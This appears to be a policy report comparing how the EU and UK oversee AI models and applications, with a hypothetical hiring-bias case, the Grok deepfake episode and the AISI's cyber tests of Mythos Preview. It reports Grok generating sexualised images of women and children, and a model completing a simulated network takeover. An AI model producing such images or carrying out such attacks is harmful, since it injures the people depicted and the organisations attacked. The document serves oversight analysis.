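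### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Some downstream providers train a model further, which changes its weights. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It then has a model provider's duties, enforced by the AI Office, but only for the modification. If it can't find out how much computing power the original developer used, and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

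Suppose that a model has 100 billion parameters, another word for weights, and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The threshold is then 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. If a recruitment-software firm trains the model on 200,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it uses

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10⁸) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

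This is about 1/80,000 of the threshold, so the firm remains a downstream provider. The same will be true of almost any firm that adapts a large model for a single purpose.

The computing power used to train a model further is easier to measure than the resulting change in its behaviour, but it is a poor predictor of that change. A little extra training can weaken a model's safeguards, or teach it to favour the kind of applicant that an employer hired in the past. The AI Office could not hold the recruitment-software firm to a model provider's duties for such a change. If the firm didn't find the problem first, it would be up to the national authority that supervises the finished tool to find it.

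### A Spanish investigation of a Portuguese product

In a hypothetical case, a firm in Lisbon starts selling a CV-screening tool built on an American company's model in mid-December 2027, just after most high-risk duties have begun. Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so before selling the tool the firm must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. The Act allows makers of hiring tools to do this themselves. No outside body has examined the tool when a rejected applicant in Madrid complains that it gives lower scores to people with Moroccan names.

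The table shows one possible course of events. Most of the steps follow the European Commission's *Article 79* page as it read in April 2026, before the July amendments. The count of working days excludes weekends but includes public holidays.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The applicant complains to the Spanish authority, which begins to investigate | None for the investigation |
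| 3 April | The authority asks the AI Office for information about the model | 30 days, until 3 May |
| 5 June | The authority finds a breach and orders the firm to correct it | At most 15 working days, until 26 June |
| 28 June | The firm has done nothing, so the authority bans the tool in Spain and notifies the Commission and the other member states | Three months for objections, until 28 September |
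| 20 September | The Portuguese authority objects | Six months from Spain's notice for the Commission to decide, until 28 December |

Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the *EU AI Act*. The Spanish authority can take the case even though the firm is Portuguese, because these authorities oversee AI systems available in their own territory. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the firm's home country would usually lead the case.

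The authority has to evaluate the tool only if it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and one applicant's suspicion may not be enough. If the authority does evaluate the tool, it must check it against all the Act's requirements. Because the suspected harm is discrimination, the authority must also inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Those bodies can request the tool's documentation and ask for tests, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of how member states are choosing their authorities.

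The authority gives the tool 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. Those with Spanish names score 71 points on average, and those with Moroccan names score 64. The firm replies that it has instructed the model to ignore names, so the fault must be the model's. The authority can test part of this claim without help by buying ordinary access to the American model and having it score the same CVs without the firm's instructions. If the gap remains, the model is probably at least part of the cause. But the test won't show whether the American company knew about the problem or had ever looked for it.

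To find out, the authority writes to the American company. Model providers must supply certain documentation to national authorities, but only the Commission can enforce that duty. If the company ignores the letter, the Spanish authority can't fine it and has to go through the AI Office. Article 75 does not define the "all appropriate efforts" the authority must make first, so the two bodies might spend weeks discussing whether one unanswered letter is enough.

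The AI Office may already have useful information, because the European Commission says providers of the most advanced models send it their safety frameworks, model reports and serious incident reports. If it doesn't have the answer, it has to ask the American company. Article 91 does not fix how long the company has to reply, so the reply could arrive after the 30 days are over. The AI Office also decides which information is relevant, and the Spanish authority may not know what the Office has left out.

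The American company may never have tested how its model scores CVs, so there may be no relevant result to pass on. The AI Office could run such a test in an evaluation under Article 92, but it may open an evaluation only to check the model provider's own compliance or to investigate systemic risk. One biased hiring tool would probably not justify an evaluation, but the same bias in many hiring tools might, since the Commission includes threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks.

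The Portuguese firm is responsible for its own product, so the gap in scores may be enough to establish a breach, whatever its cause. The Spanish authority can then order the firm to correct the tool or take it off the market. In 15 working days, the firm could remove names from the CVs or perhaps switch to another model, but it couldn't get the American company to retrain its model. Removing names may not be enough if the model also responds to a candidate's school, languages or address.

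The firm must correct the tool in every EU country where it has sold it. If the Spanish authority thinks the breach goes beyond Spain, it must also tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered. The firm might fix the problem at this stage, which would make a ban unnecessary.

In the table, the firm disputes the finding and doesn't change the tool. Spain's notice of the ban must identify the tool and its supply chain, describe the alleged breach and include the firm's arguments. Authorities elsewhere can therefore learn which model is involved and check other hiring tools that use it, although Article 79 doesn't require them to do so. If neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must also restrict the tool. Until then, an employer in Lisbon or Paris can keep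 using it unless the authority there acts.

The Portuguese authority might object because it ran its own test, with Portuguese CVs and job advertisements, and found no gap. Both results could be correct, since a tool may work differently in different languages. Article 81 then requires the Commission to consult the Spanish authority and the firm and to decide whether the ban is justified. If it is, every member state has to restrict the tool; otherwise, Spain has to lift the ban.

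By 28 December, 353 days have passed since the complaint. The time limits in the table account for 234 of them. The other 119 are guesses, mostly about how long the Spanish authority's investigation would take, and a real investigation could take much longer. The American company might also retire the model version the authority tested. The Portuguese firm could then argue that the evidence no longer applies to the tool it sells, and the authority would have to repeat at least some of its tests.

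### Whether there are enough people to do the work

The AI Office had more than 140 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Virkkunen's answer to Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The UK's institute has more technical staff than this unit, although it has no law to enforce. The European unit is small for the work it may have to do, which includes checking replies from dozens of companies, evaluating models and, from December 2027, helping authorities in 27 countries investigate high-risk systems.

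When enforcement began, the Commission was planning 40 new positions, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise models alone.

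The AI Office can also draw on outside help. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who first met in the summer of 2026, and national authorities can also ask for their support. At most 12 of the 60 may be nationals of countries outside the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which limits recruitment from the United States and the United Kingdom. The EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model, provides support as well. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely only on what providers tell it.

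National authorities are less prepared. Every member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. One week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had not announced any authority, and 21 had not submitted a law to put the Act into effect, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Spain had published its plans by then, but Portugal had not. France was reportedly late because it had difficulty dividing the powers between existing bodies. Luxembourg had a bill ready months ahead, but its parliament was still considering it on deadline day.

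Member states also have to name a single contact point through which other countries and the Commission can reach their authorities. Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. Others may have named theirs since. When enforcement began in August, the Commission said that the effectiveness of enforcement would depend partly on member states naming their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

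Missing authorities would also affect the Spanish case. Most of the plans published by July 2025 spread market surveillance across several existing bodies. Without a working contact point, Spain's notice might not reach the right body within the three months allowed for objections. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified throughout the EU. A country without a working authority would then have accepted the ban without examining it, and would have nobody to enforce it.

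## European Union: one company making both model and application

When one company makes both the model and the application, only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act against it as the application's provider. If the American company in the Spanish case had built and sold the CV-screening tool itself, the Spanish authority could not have banned the tool.

The version of Article 75(1) that lawmakers adopted in 2024 let the AI Office monitor and supervise an application built on a general-purpose model if the same provider had developed both, but it did not rule out action by national authorities. That version never applied, because its replacement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the 2024 version was due to start. The AI Office's exclusive competence, meaning that no other authority may do the same work, began on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus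 on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

The rule changed several times along the way.

| | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, February 2026 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's competence | Not exclusive | Exclusive | Exclusive | Exclusive |
| Who must have made both model and application | One provider | One provider | One provider, or several in the same undertaking | One provider, or several in the same undertaking |
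| Applications within very large online platforms | No special rule | Included | Included | Included |
| Exceptions | None listed | Products under EU product safety laws | Also critical infrastructure | Also certain police, border, financial and court systems |

An undertaking is a business that may consist of several legally separate companies. A developer might train a model in one subsidiary and sell products through another. Under the 2024 wording, it could have argued that the two subsidiaries were different providers.

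Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission designates online platforms and search engines as "very large" if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If an application is part of a designated service, the AI Office supervises the application's provider, regardless of who developed the model.

### What stays with national authorities

Some applications remain under national supervision even when one company made both parts. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 75 lists four groups:

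- AI systems related to products under the EU's product safety laws, such as medical devices and toys
- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or, in connection with regulated financial services, financial institutions
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice, such as tools that help judges research the law

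National authorities therefore supervise a medical assistant that counts as a medical device, even if the model's developer sells it, while the AI Office supervises a hiring tool from the same developer. If a bank trains its own model and uses it to score borrowers, its financial supervisor remains responsible. But the exception covers systems that financial institutions provide, so the AI Office appears to be responsible for a credit-scoring tool that a model developer sells to banks.

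Most deployers also stay under national supervision. If an employer in Madrid buys the American company's hiring tool, the Spanish authority supervises how the employer uses it, and the AI Office supervises how the American company made it. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider, as when the American company uses the tool to recruit its own staff.

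### Who has to tell whom

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines these to include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened, but must report to the AI Office instead if that office supervises the system.

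The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the American company has its representative in Dublin and its tool discriminates against applicants in Madrid, the information goes to Dublin. Paragraph 1a does not mention the authority in Madrid, which would be better placed to interview the employer and the applicants.

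Before the AI Office bans, restricts or withdraws an application in a country, it must notify that country's market surveillance authority. The authority has no veto, but the AI Office must consult national authorities "where appropriate". National authorities must help the AI Office with inspections and other enforcement on their territory. If an investigation requires access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must help.

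Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale. The AI Office is responsible for this assessment for the systems it supervises, but the Commission must assign the work to notified bodies, organisations that member states have approved to assess products. The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task if the body does it badly.

This duty will affect few products at first. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only ones on the Act's high-risk list that currently involve notified bodies, apart from products under EU safety laws, which mostly stay with national authorities.

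A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to investigate. The authority must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules and give well-founded reasons for its suspicion. The request has to go through the country's single contact point, which many member states had still not named in March 2026. The AI Office has four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. If it proceeds, it must report major developments and the outcome to the contact point.

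### The same hiring tool under two supervisors

In the Spanish case, the authority asked for information about the American model on 3 April 2028 and banned the Portuguese firm's tool on 28 June. If the American company had sold the tool itself, the Spanish authority might have requested an investigation on 3 April. The AI Office would then have had until 3 August just to decide whether to act, 36 days after the actual ban. Article 75 sets no deadline for completing an investigation.

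The AI Office would have an easier investigation, though. It could ask the same company about the tool's instructions and the model's training, without waiting for one authority to request information from another. If the fault was in the model, the company could change it, which the Portuguese firm could not do. The AI Office could restrict the tool in every member state after notifying national authorities, whereas in the Spanish case other countries would not have had to follow the ban until the Commission settled the Portuguese objection in December.

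For a job applicant, however, the risk may be the same. If both companies used the same weights, instructions and data for the same employers, their tools would give a CV the same score, apart from any random variation. Vishwarupe and colleagues' formula for a product's behaviour has no term for who owns the product's parts.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, justifies central supervision partly by the "reach and impacts" of these applications. That fits the largest model developers, which have products with hundreds of millions of users, but the rule depends on reach only for very large platforms. A small firm that trained its own general-purpose model and sold a hiring tool to ten employers would come under the AI Office, while a larger firm that bought access to its model and sold a tool to ten thousand employers would come under national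 authorities.

A change of ownership could also change the supervisor. If the American company bought the Portuguese firm, the firm's tool would probably move to the AI Office's supervision even if the product stayed the same. If a model developer rebuilt its tool on a competitor's model, the tool would move out of the AI Office's supervision. Article 75 doesn't specify who supervises a tool that uses both its developer's own model and a competitor's. This is a realistic design for a product that sends easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model.

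The division of work between the two supervisors therefore depends more on who can get the evidence than on how much harm a product might do. Giving the work to the AI Office is sensible when one company holds all the evidence. But the two supervisors may interpret the same requirement differently for competing hiring tools, and Article 75(1) provides no way to reconcile their interpretations.

### The case for central supervision

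The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) was part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The Commission already supervised the largest platforms and was about to enforce the rules for models. It argued that also supervising the applications that belonged to both would let it apply the different laws coherently. It estimated that supervising these applications and running a test environment for companies would take the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. Member states would save money because they would no longer supervise these applications.

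Data protection law provides another argument for centralisation. Many large American technology companies chose Ireland as their EU base. The home country's authority usually leads cases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so people throughout the EU depended on the Irish authority, whose critics complained for years about delays. When lawmakers wrote the DSA, they gave the Commission direct powers over the largest platforms.

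The comparison with the GDPR is only partly convincing, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority. A slow authority in one country would not stop the others. The more likely problem is that 27 authorities would examine the same chatbot and reach different conclusions. Central supervision would prevent that, but it could bring back the GDPR's delays if the AI Office had too many cases or was reluctant to open them.

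Two data protection bodies raised this problem in January 2026 in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees EU institutions. They accepted that centralising enforcement would help, but doubted that a general duty to cooperate would let national authorities start a case if the AI Office had not acted or did not want to. They also asked for a clearer definition of which models would trigger the AI Office's competence, and for close coordination with data protection authorities.

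The four-month procedure partly addresses the concerns of the EDPB and EDPS. A national authority can now make the AI Office consider a case and give reasons if it refuses. But the authority still can't take the case itself if it finds those reasons unconvincing.

### Objections from member states

Estonia raised a more fundamental objection in the governments' written comments of February 2026 (Council of the European Union, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026). It questioned whether exclusive competence was compatible with subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. Estonia wanted the AI Office to handle only cross-border cases, which would have left purely local problems to national authorities. But few products from large model developers are on sale in only one country.

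Ireland wanted the EU to check whether the division of work under the DSA had worked before centralising anything else. It proposed that the AI Office handle applications within very large platforms only if the authority in the platform's home country had not acted. Ireland, where many of the platforms are based, argued that the Commission's approach undermined the principle that a company's home country supervises it. Ireland's proposal would have kept national expertise in use, but it might also have preserved the dependence on one authority that had caused complaints under the GDPR.

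Austria's main concern was independence. It argued that an authority that inspects AI used by police, migration authorities or courts gains deep insight into their internal work, and that an EU body with political functions should not have this access. Austria thought it likely that some of these public bodies would develop both a general-purpose model and the applications built on it, which would bring them under the AI Office. The objection applies especially to that office because the Act's definitions, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, state that every reference to the AI Office means the Commission.

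Austria also claimed that a general-purpose application could not be a high-risk system, because a high-risk system needs a specific purpose to be checked against. On this reading, the AI Office would never have supervised high-risk systems under the 2024 text. Austria seems to have confused the application with the model. A company can build a tool with one narrow purpose, such as ranking job applicants, on a general-purpose model. The final law reflects this by giving the AI Office duties for high-risk systems.

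The Netherlands wanted national authorities to keep their powers over AI used for public benefits, law enforcement, migration and justice. The final exceptions meet much of what Austria and the Netherlands asked for on policing, borders and courts, but they do not cover public benefits. If a social security agency buys a benefits tool from a model developer, national authorities will supervise the agency as the deployer, and the AI Office will supervise the developer as the provider.

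Czechia and Italy complained that "undertaking" was undefined. Italy warned that countries might interpret it differently and that the AI Office and national authorities might then both claim a case, or both decline it. It suggested "group" as a clearer word. The final Article 75 keeps "undertaking" without defining it. EU competition law gives the word a broad meaning based on economic control, which may settle most cases. But a joint venture between a model developer and a software firm could still be hard to classify.

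Sweden supported the AI Office's supervision of deployers within a provider's group, but feared that requests for help would take too much of its authorities' time. It wanted a right to refuse requests in clearly defined circumstances, but paragraph 1b does not provide one. Malta wanted the AI Office to justify its requests by the nature or scale of the case. Portugal asked how the AI Office would share incident reports when an incident required action in a particular country. The final rule only partly answers this, because the information goes to the provider's country.

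The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted its own amendments in March and replaced them in June with the text it had agreed with the Council. Austria had wanted the AI Act's bans to remain entirely under national enforcement, but its proposal failed. This matters for the best-known case of one company controlling a model, an application and a platform.

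### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which also develops the models behind it. In 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which is a very large online platform under the DSA. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some made the same requests about pictures of children. Grok posted the results as public replies on X.

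Authorities in the EU used laws that already applied. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January it opened a formal DSA investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in the EU. In February French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in a criminal investigation that they had widened to cover the images. Also in February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry under the GDPR.

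Outside the EU, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks of the first wave of images. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of such images.

X first limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying users. In mid-January it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after the company promised better safeguards.

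None of these authorities relied on the AI Act, which did not then prohibit sexual deepfakes. Spain proposed adding a ban to the amendments that EU governments were already negotiating. According to the Council of the European Union, Ireland and Belgium supported the proposal's aim, Slovenia warned against duplicating other EU laws, and Finland did not want new prohibitions to delay the rest of the package. The final law bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

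### Who would have been responsible for Grok

The same events would have had different consequences under the AI Act depending on when they happened.

| Date of the events | Relevant rules in the AI Act | Who could enforce them against xAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Duties for model providers, but no power to enforce them yet and no ban on sexual deepfakes | Nobody |
| 2 August to 1 December 2026 | Enforceable duties for model providers and some transparency rules, but still no ban | AI Office |
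| From 2 December 2026 | The bans as well | AI Office |

Between August and December, the AI Office is responsible for Grok on two grounds. The same undertaking provides both the chatbot and its model, and the chatbot is part of a very large platform. Only the first ground applies to Grok's separate website and app, but it is enough to make the AI Office responsible for them too. Even so, the AI Office has little to enforce against sexual images during these months. It could ask whether xAI had dealt with systemic risks from the model, but it would have to show that the images amounted to such a risk. The duty to mark AI-generated output would help little, because a labelled intimate image is still harmful, and systems already on sale in August do not have to comply with that duty until December.

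Under the ban, which applies from December, a provider may not sell an AI system intended to produce the prohibited material. It also may not sell a system intended for another purpose if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such material and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Grok would be a system with another purpose. Users produced the images openly and repeatedly in January, so the central question would be whether xAI's safeguards were adequate.

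The European Union gives examples of safeguards in the preamble to its amendments. Some change the model, such as cleaning its training data or training it to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the application, such as filters on requests and outputs, limits on use and systems for detecting abuse. xAI can use all of these. A firm that builds an image editor on another company's model can add filters but usually can't retrain the model, so a national authority would have to decide what it could reasonably expect of the firm.

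The ban would also probably not cover some of the bikini pictures that caused outrage in January. For adults, it covers realistic depictions, made without consent, of identifiable people's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. The preamble excludes pictures of partly naked people whose intimate parts are not visible, although it counts exposed buttocks as intimate.

Testing the safeguards is legally difficult because an evaluator may have to request child sexual abuse material to find out whether a system will produce it. The preamble allows legitimate red-teaming only where national law recognises it as a defence, so a test that is legal in one country might be a crime in another.

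Suppose a Spanish authority discovered a new wave of such images on 2 December 2026. It would have to send its evidence to the AI Office, which would have until 2 April 2027 to say whether it would act. The AI Office could start much sooner on its own initiative. Indonesia blocked Grok under its own law in January, but if the AI Office didn't start early, the Spanish authority couldn't use the AI Act to do the same while it waited. Spanish prosecutors and data protection officials could still use criminal law and the GDPR.

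Ireland's amendment would have left Grok with the AI Office, which would still have had exclusive competence because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot. The amendment would have given home-country authorities the first chance to act only where the AI Office's competence came from the platform. Under Austria's amendment, national authorities would have enforced the ban against xAI. Several of them might have moved faster than the AI Office, but xAI could then have faced conflicting orders about the same safeguards.

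Central supervision doesn't let the Commission freely pool its evidence, either. For an AI system within a very large platform, the preamble treats the DSA's risk assessments and audits as the starting point. It also specifies that officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office might therefore have to ask X for documents the Commission already holds. If X had already received a final fine under another law for the same conduct, the AI Office would have to take that into account.

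National authorities will enforce the ban against most other companies. If a small firm in Cyprus sells a "nudification" app, made specifically to undress people in photographs, the Cypriot authority or one in another country where the app is available can act. The same applies if the firm builds the app on xAI's model, as long as the app isn't part of a very large platform. A photo agency that uses Grok to make intimate images of celebrities would break the ban as a deployer and also answer to a national authority. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the police, rather than either set of AI supervisors, would handle the case of a teenager who uses Grok to undress a classmate.

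## United Kingdom: a testing institute beside sector regulators

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most advanced models by agreement with their developers. The regulator for each field oversees AI applications in that field, under laws that Parliament mostly passed for other purposes. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none works on AI alone, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

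### What each body can demand

A developer that launches a model without giving the institute access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, breaks no law. If the institute tests a model and finds something dangerous, it can warn the developer, advise ministers or publish the result, but it can't order the developer to change the model or delay its release.

Regulators can give orders, but mostly to other companies.

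| Body | Main law | Whom it can order to give information | What a refusal can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | None | Nobody | No legal penalty |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Data Protection Act 2018 | Organisations that handle personal data, including developers that train models on it | A fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
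| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Bank of England | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Mainly the banks, insurers and other firms they authorise | A fine with no upper limit, or loss of permission to do business |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Mainly social networks, search engines and similar services | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
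| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 and a 2021 Act | Makers and suppliers of medical devices | Prosecution |

The ICO comes closest to having power over model developers, because many of them train on personal data. But it can only ask about data protection, so it couldn't use its powers to find out whether a model can break into a network. The FCA can ask a bank how the developer trained the model behind its chatbot, but the bank may not know. No British body has the AI Office's general power to require developers to provide this information.

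Hiring is one of the least supervised uses of AI. An applicant who believes that a CV-screening tool marked her down because of her name can take the employer to an employment tribunal under the Equality Act 2010, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate the employer. But Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reports that a witness from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told a parliamentary inquiry that no regulator oversees AI in recruitment. The AI Security Institute is unlikely to have tested the underlying model for this kind of bias, because the government announced when it renamed the institute in February 2025 that the institute would not focus on bias.

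### The Mythos Preview test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had given the institute early access, according to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had run cyber tests on models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier ones.

The main test in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from finding out what was on it to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

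The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The result may not apply to large banks, which are probably better defended.

The institute's later result of 6 in 10 came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, which it tested in May. With so few attempts, chance could account for the difference. But *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a bank or regulator that relied on the April result would have had outdated information within about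 five weeks.

### How the result reached financial regulators

The institute made its April findings public. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, for further advice.

The Bank of England was already preparing to discuss Mythos at the next meetings of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together financial firms and public authorities, and of the group's AI taskforce. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported on 13 April that the Treasury, the FCA and the NCSC would attend. On 22 April the group said that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

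The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury sounded less comfortable in a joint statement in May. They warned that firms that had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed. Current models, they wrote, could already do more in cyber security than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They wanted firms to find and fix weaknesses faster, check their suppliers' software and practise recovering from attacks. They did not intend the statement to introduce new expectations. It mentions neither Mythos nor the institute, so it doesn't show whether the FCA used the April evaluation.

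The Bank's use of the institute's work is much better documented. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites the institute's tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reprints one of its charts, and repeats the warning that the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also cites evidence from outside the institute, including that Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software and that Mozilla had fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate.

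From this evidence the Bank worked out what might happen to the financial system. It considered three scenarios:

- In the best case, defenders keep ahead of attackers, but firms have to install software fixes constantly and depend more on a few AI companies.
- In the middle case, large firms defend themselves well, but an attack on a smaller supplier that many of them share disrupts several at once.
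- In the worst case, models improve quickly, criminals soon get access to them, and unfixed weaknesses accumulate until an attack affects the whole system.

The Bank also pointed out that the fixes themselves could cause outages, even if no criminal ever uses the model. If banks have to change their software in a hurry to fix thousands of newly discovered weaknesses, some of the changes will go wrong. Seeing this risk takes someone who knows how banks test their software and which suppliers they share. An evaluator could not have learned of it from a simulated network.

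None of this is a formal channel between the institute and the Bank. In June Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked the Bank who was in charge of the response for financial services and whether the government had helped it. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) replied that the Treasury was the lead government department for the sector's resilience, although regulators, government and security authorities shared the responsibility. He added that the institute had attended a meeting of the resilience group in May, and that the Bank could draw on its "guidance and expertise".

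Neither this letter nor the *Financial Stability Report* mentions any duty on the institute to send its results to regulators, any deadline for doing so, or any procedure for handling findings that a developer wants to keep confidential. The institute may have told the Bank more in private than it published, but a regulator with fewer government contacts could not count on getting similar information.

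The NCSC has closer links with the institute. The two published joint advice on how defenders can prepare for the most advanced models, and the institute calls NCSC staff colleagues. The NCSC also helped write the guidance the resilience group issued to financial firms in June. Neither the institute nor the Bank states in its account whether the Mythos Preview result changed the NCSC's advice.

As Bailey (2026) explained in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, the Bank requires banks to prove, through stress tests and penetration tests (attempted break-ins by hired experts), that they can withstand attacks and recover from them. Once the Bank had the result, it could make those tests harder, but it could not tell Anthropic to strengthen the model's safeguards or limit who could use it.

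The law gives financial regulators some reach beyond banks. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then set rules for the services it supplies to financial firms. In April the Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into this regime before the end of 2026, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). By 9 July Bailey expected designations within days. Designations could help if a bank's own AI supplier failed, but they would do little about a criminal who used the same company's model to attack the bank.

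### What a product test can find

The MHRA runs a different kind of test, the AI Airlock, which is a trial scheme for AI software that counts as a medical device. The agency chose five products for the first round in December 2024 and seven for a second round in 2025. One of the first-round products drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. Another uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from official guidelines.

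The agency and the products' makers try to work out what evidence would establish that such software is safe. They look at how to detect statements the software has invented, how well it can explain its output to clinicians, and how to notice if it gets worse after it goes on sale. The scheme has therefore produced more lessons about evidence than judgments on products. Taking part is not approval, and a maker still has to meet the normal requirements before selling the device.

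Someone testing the guideline tool can compare its answers with the guidelines and watch clinicians use it, which the institute's cyber tests were not designed to do. But the MHRA learns about the underlying model mainly through the product's maker, which may know little about it if another company trained it. The agency's powers apply to the device and the companies that make and supply it, and a general-purpose model is not normally a medical device.

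In Project Logos, the Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to simulate a financial market in which AI agents manage portfolios. The Bank wants to know whether many agents might react to news in the same way and worsen a market fall. An agent that performs well when tested alone could still contribute to this problem. The project does not assess any product on sale. The Bank found that trading firms were still using the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and other low-risk work.

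### The case for a single regulator

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year examining whether existing law protects people from harm by AI, and concluded in September 2026 that it does not. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

Much of the committee's argument concerns the boundary between models and applications. British law applies mainly when an organisation uses AI, so responsibility falls on deployers. The committee thinks powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers. An employer who buys a hiring tool usually has less money and technical knowledge than the company that trained the model, and is less able to prevent harm.

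The committee's press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, adds that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release that would pose unacceptable risks. This is accurate for models and most non-medical products, but too sweeping for medicine, where riskier devices already need an outside assessment before sale.

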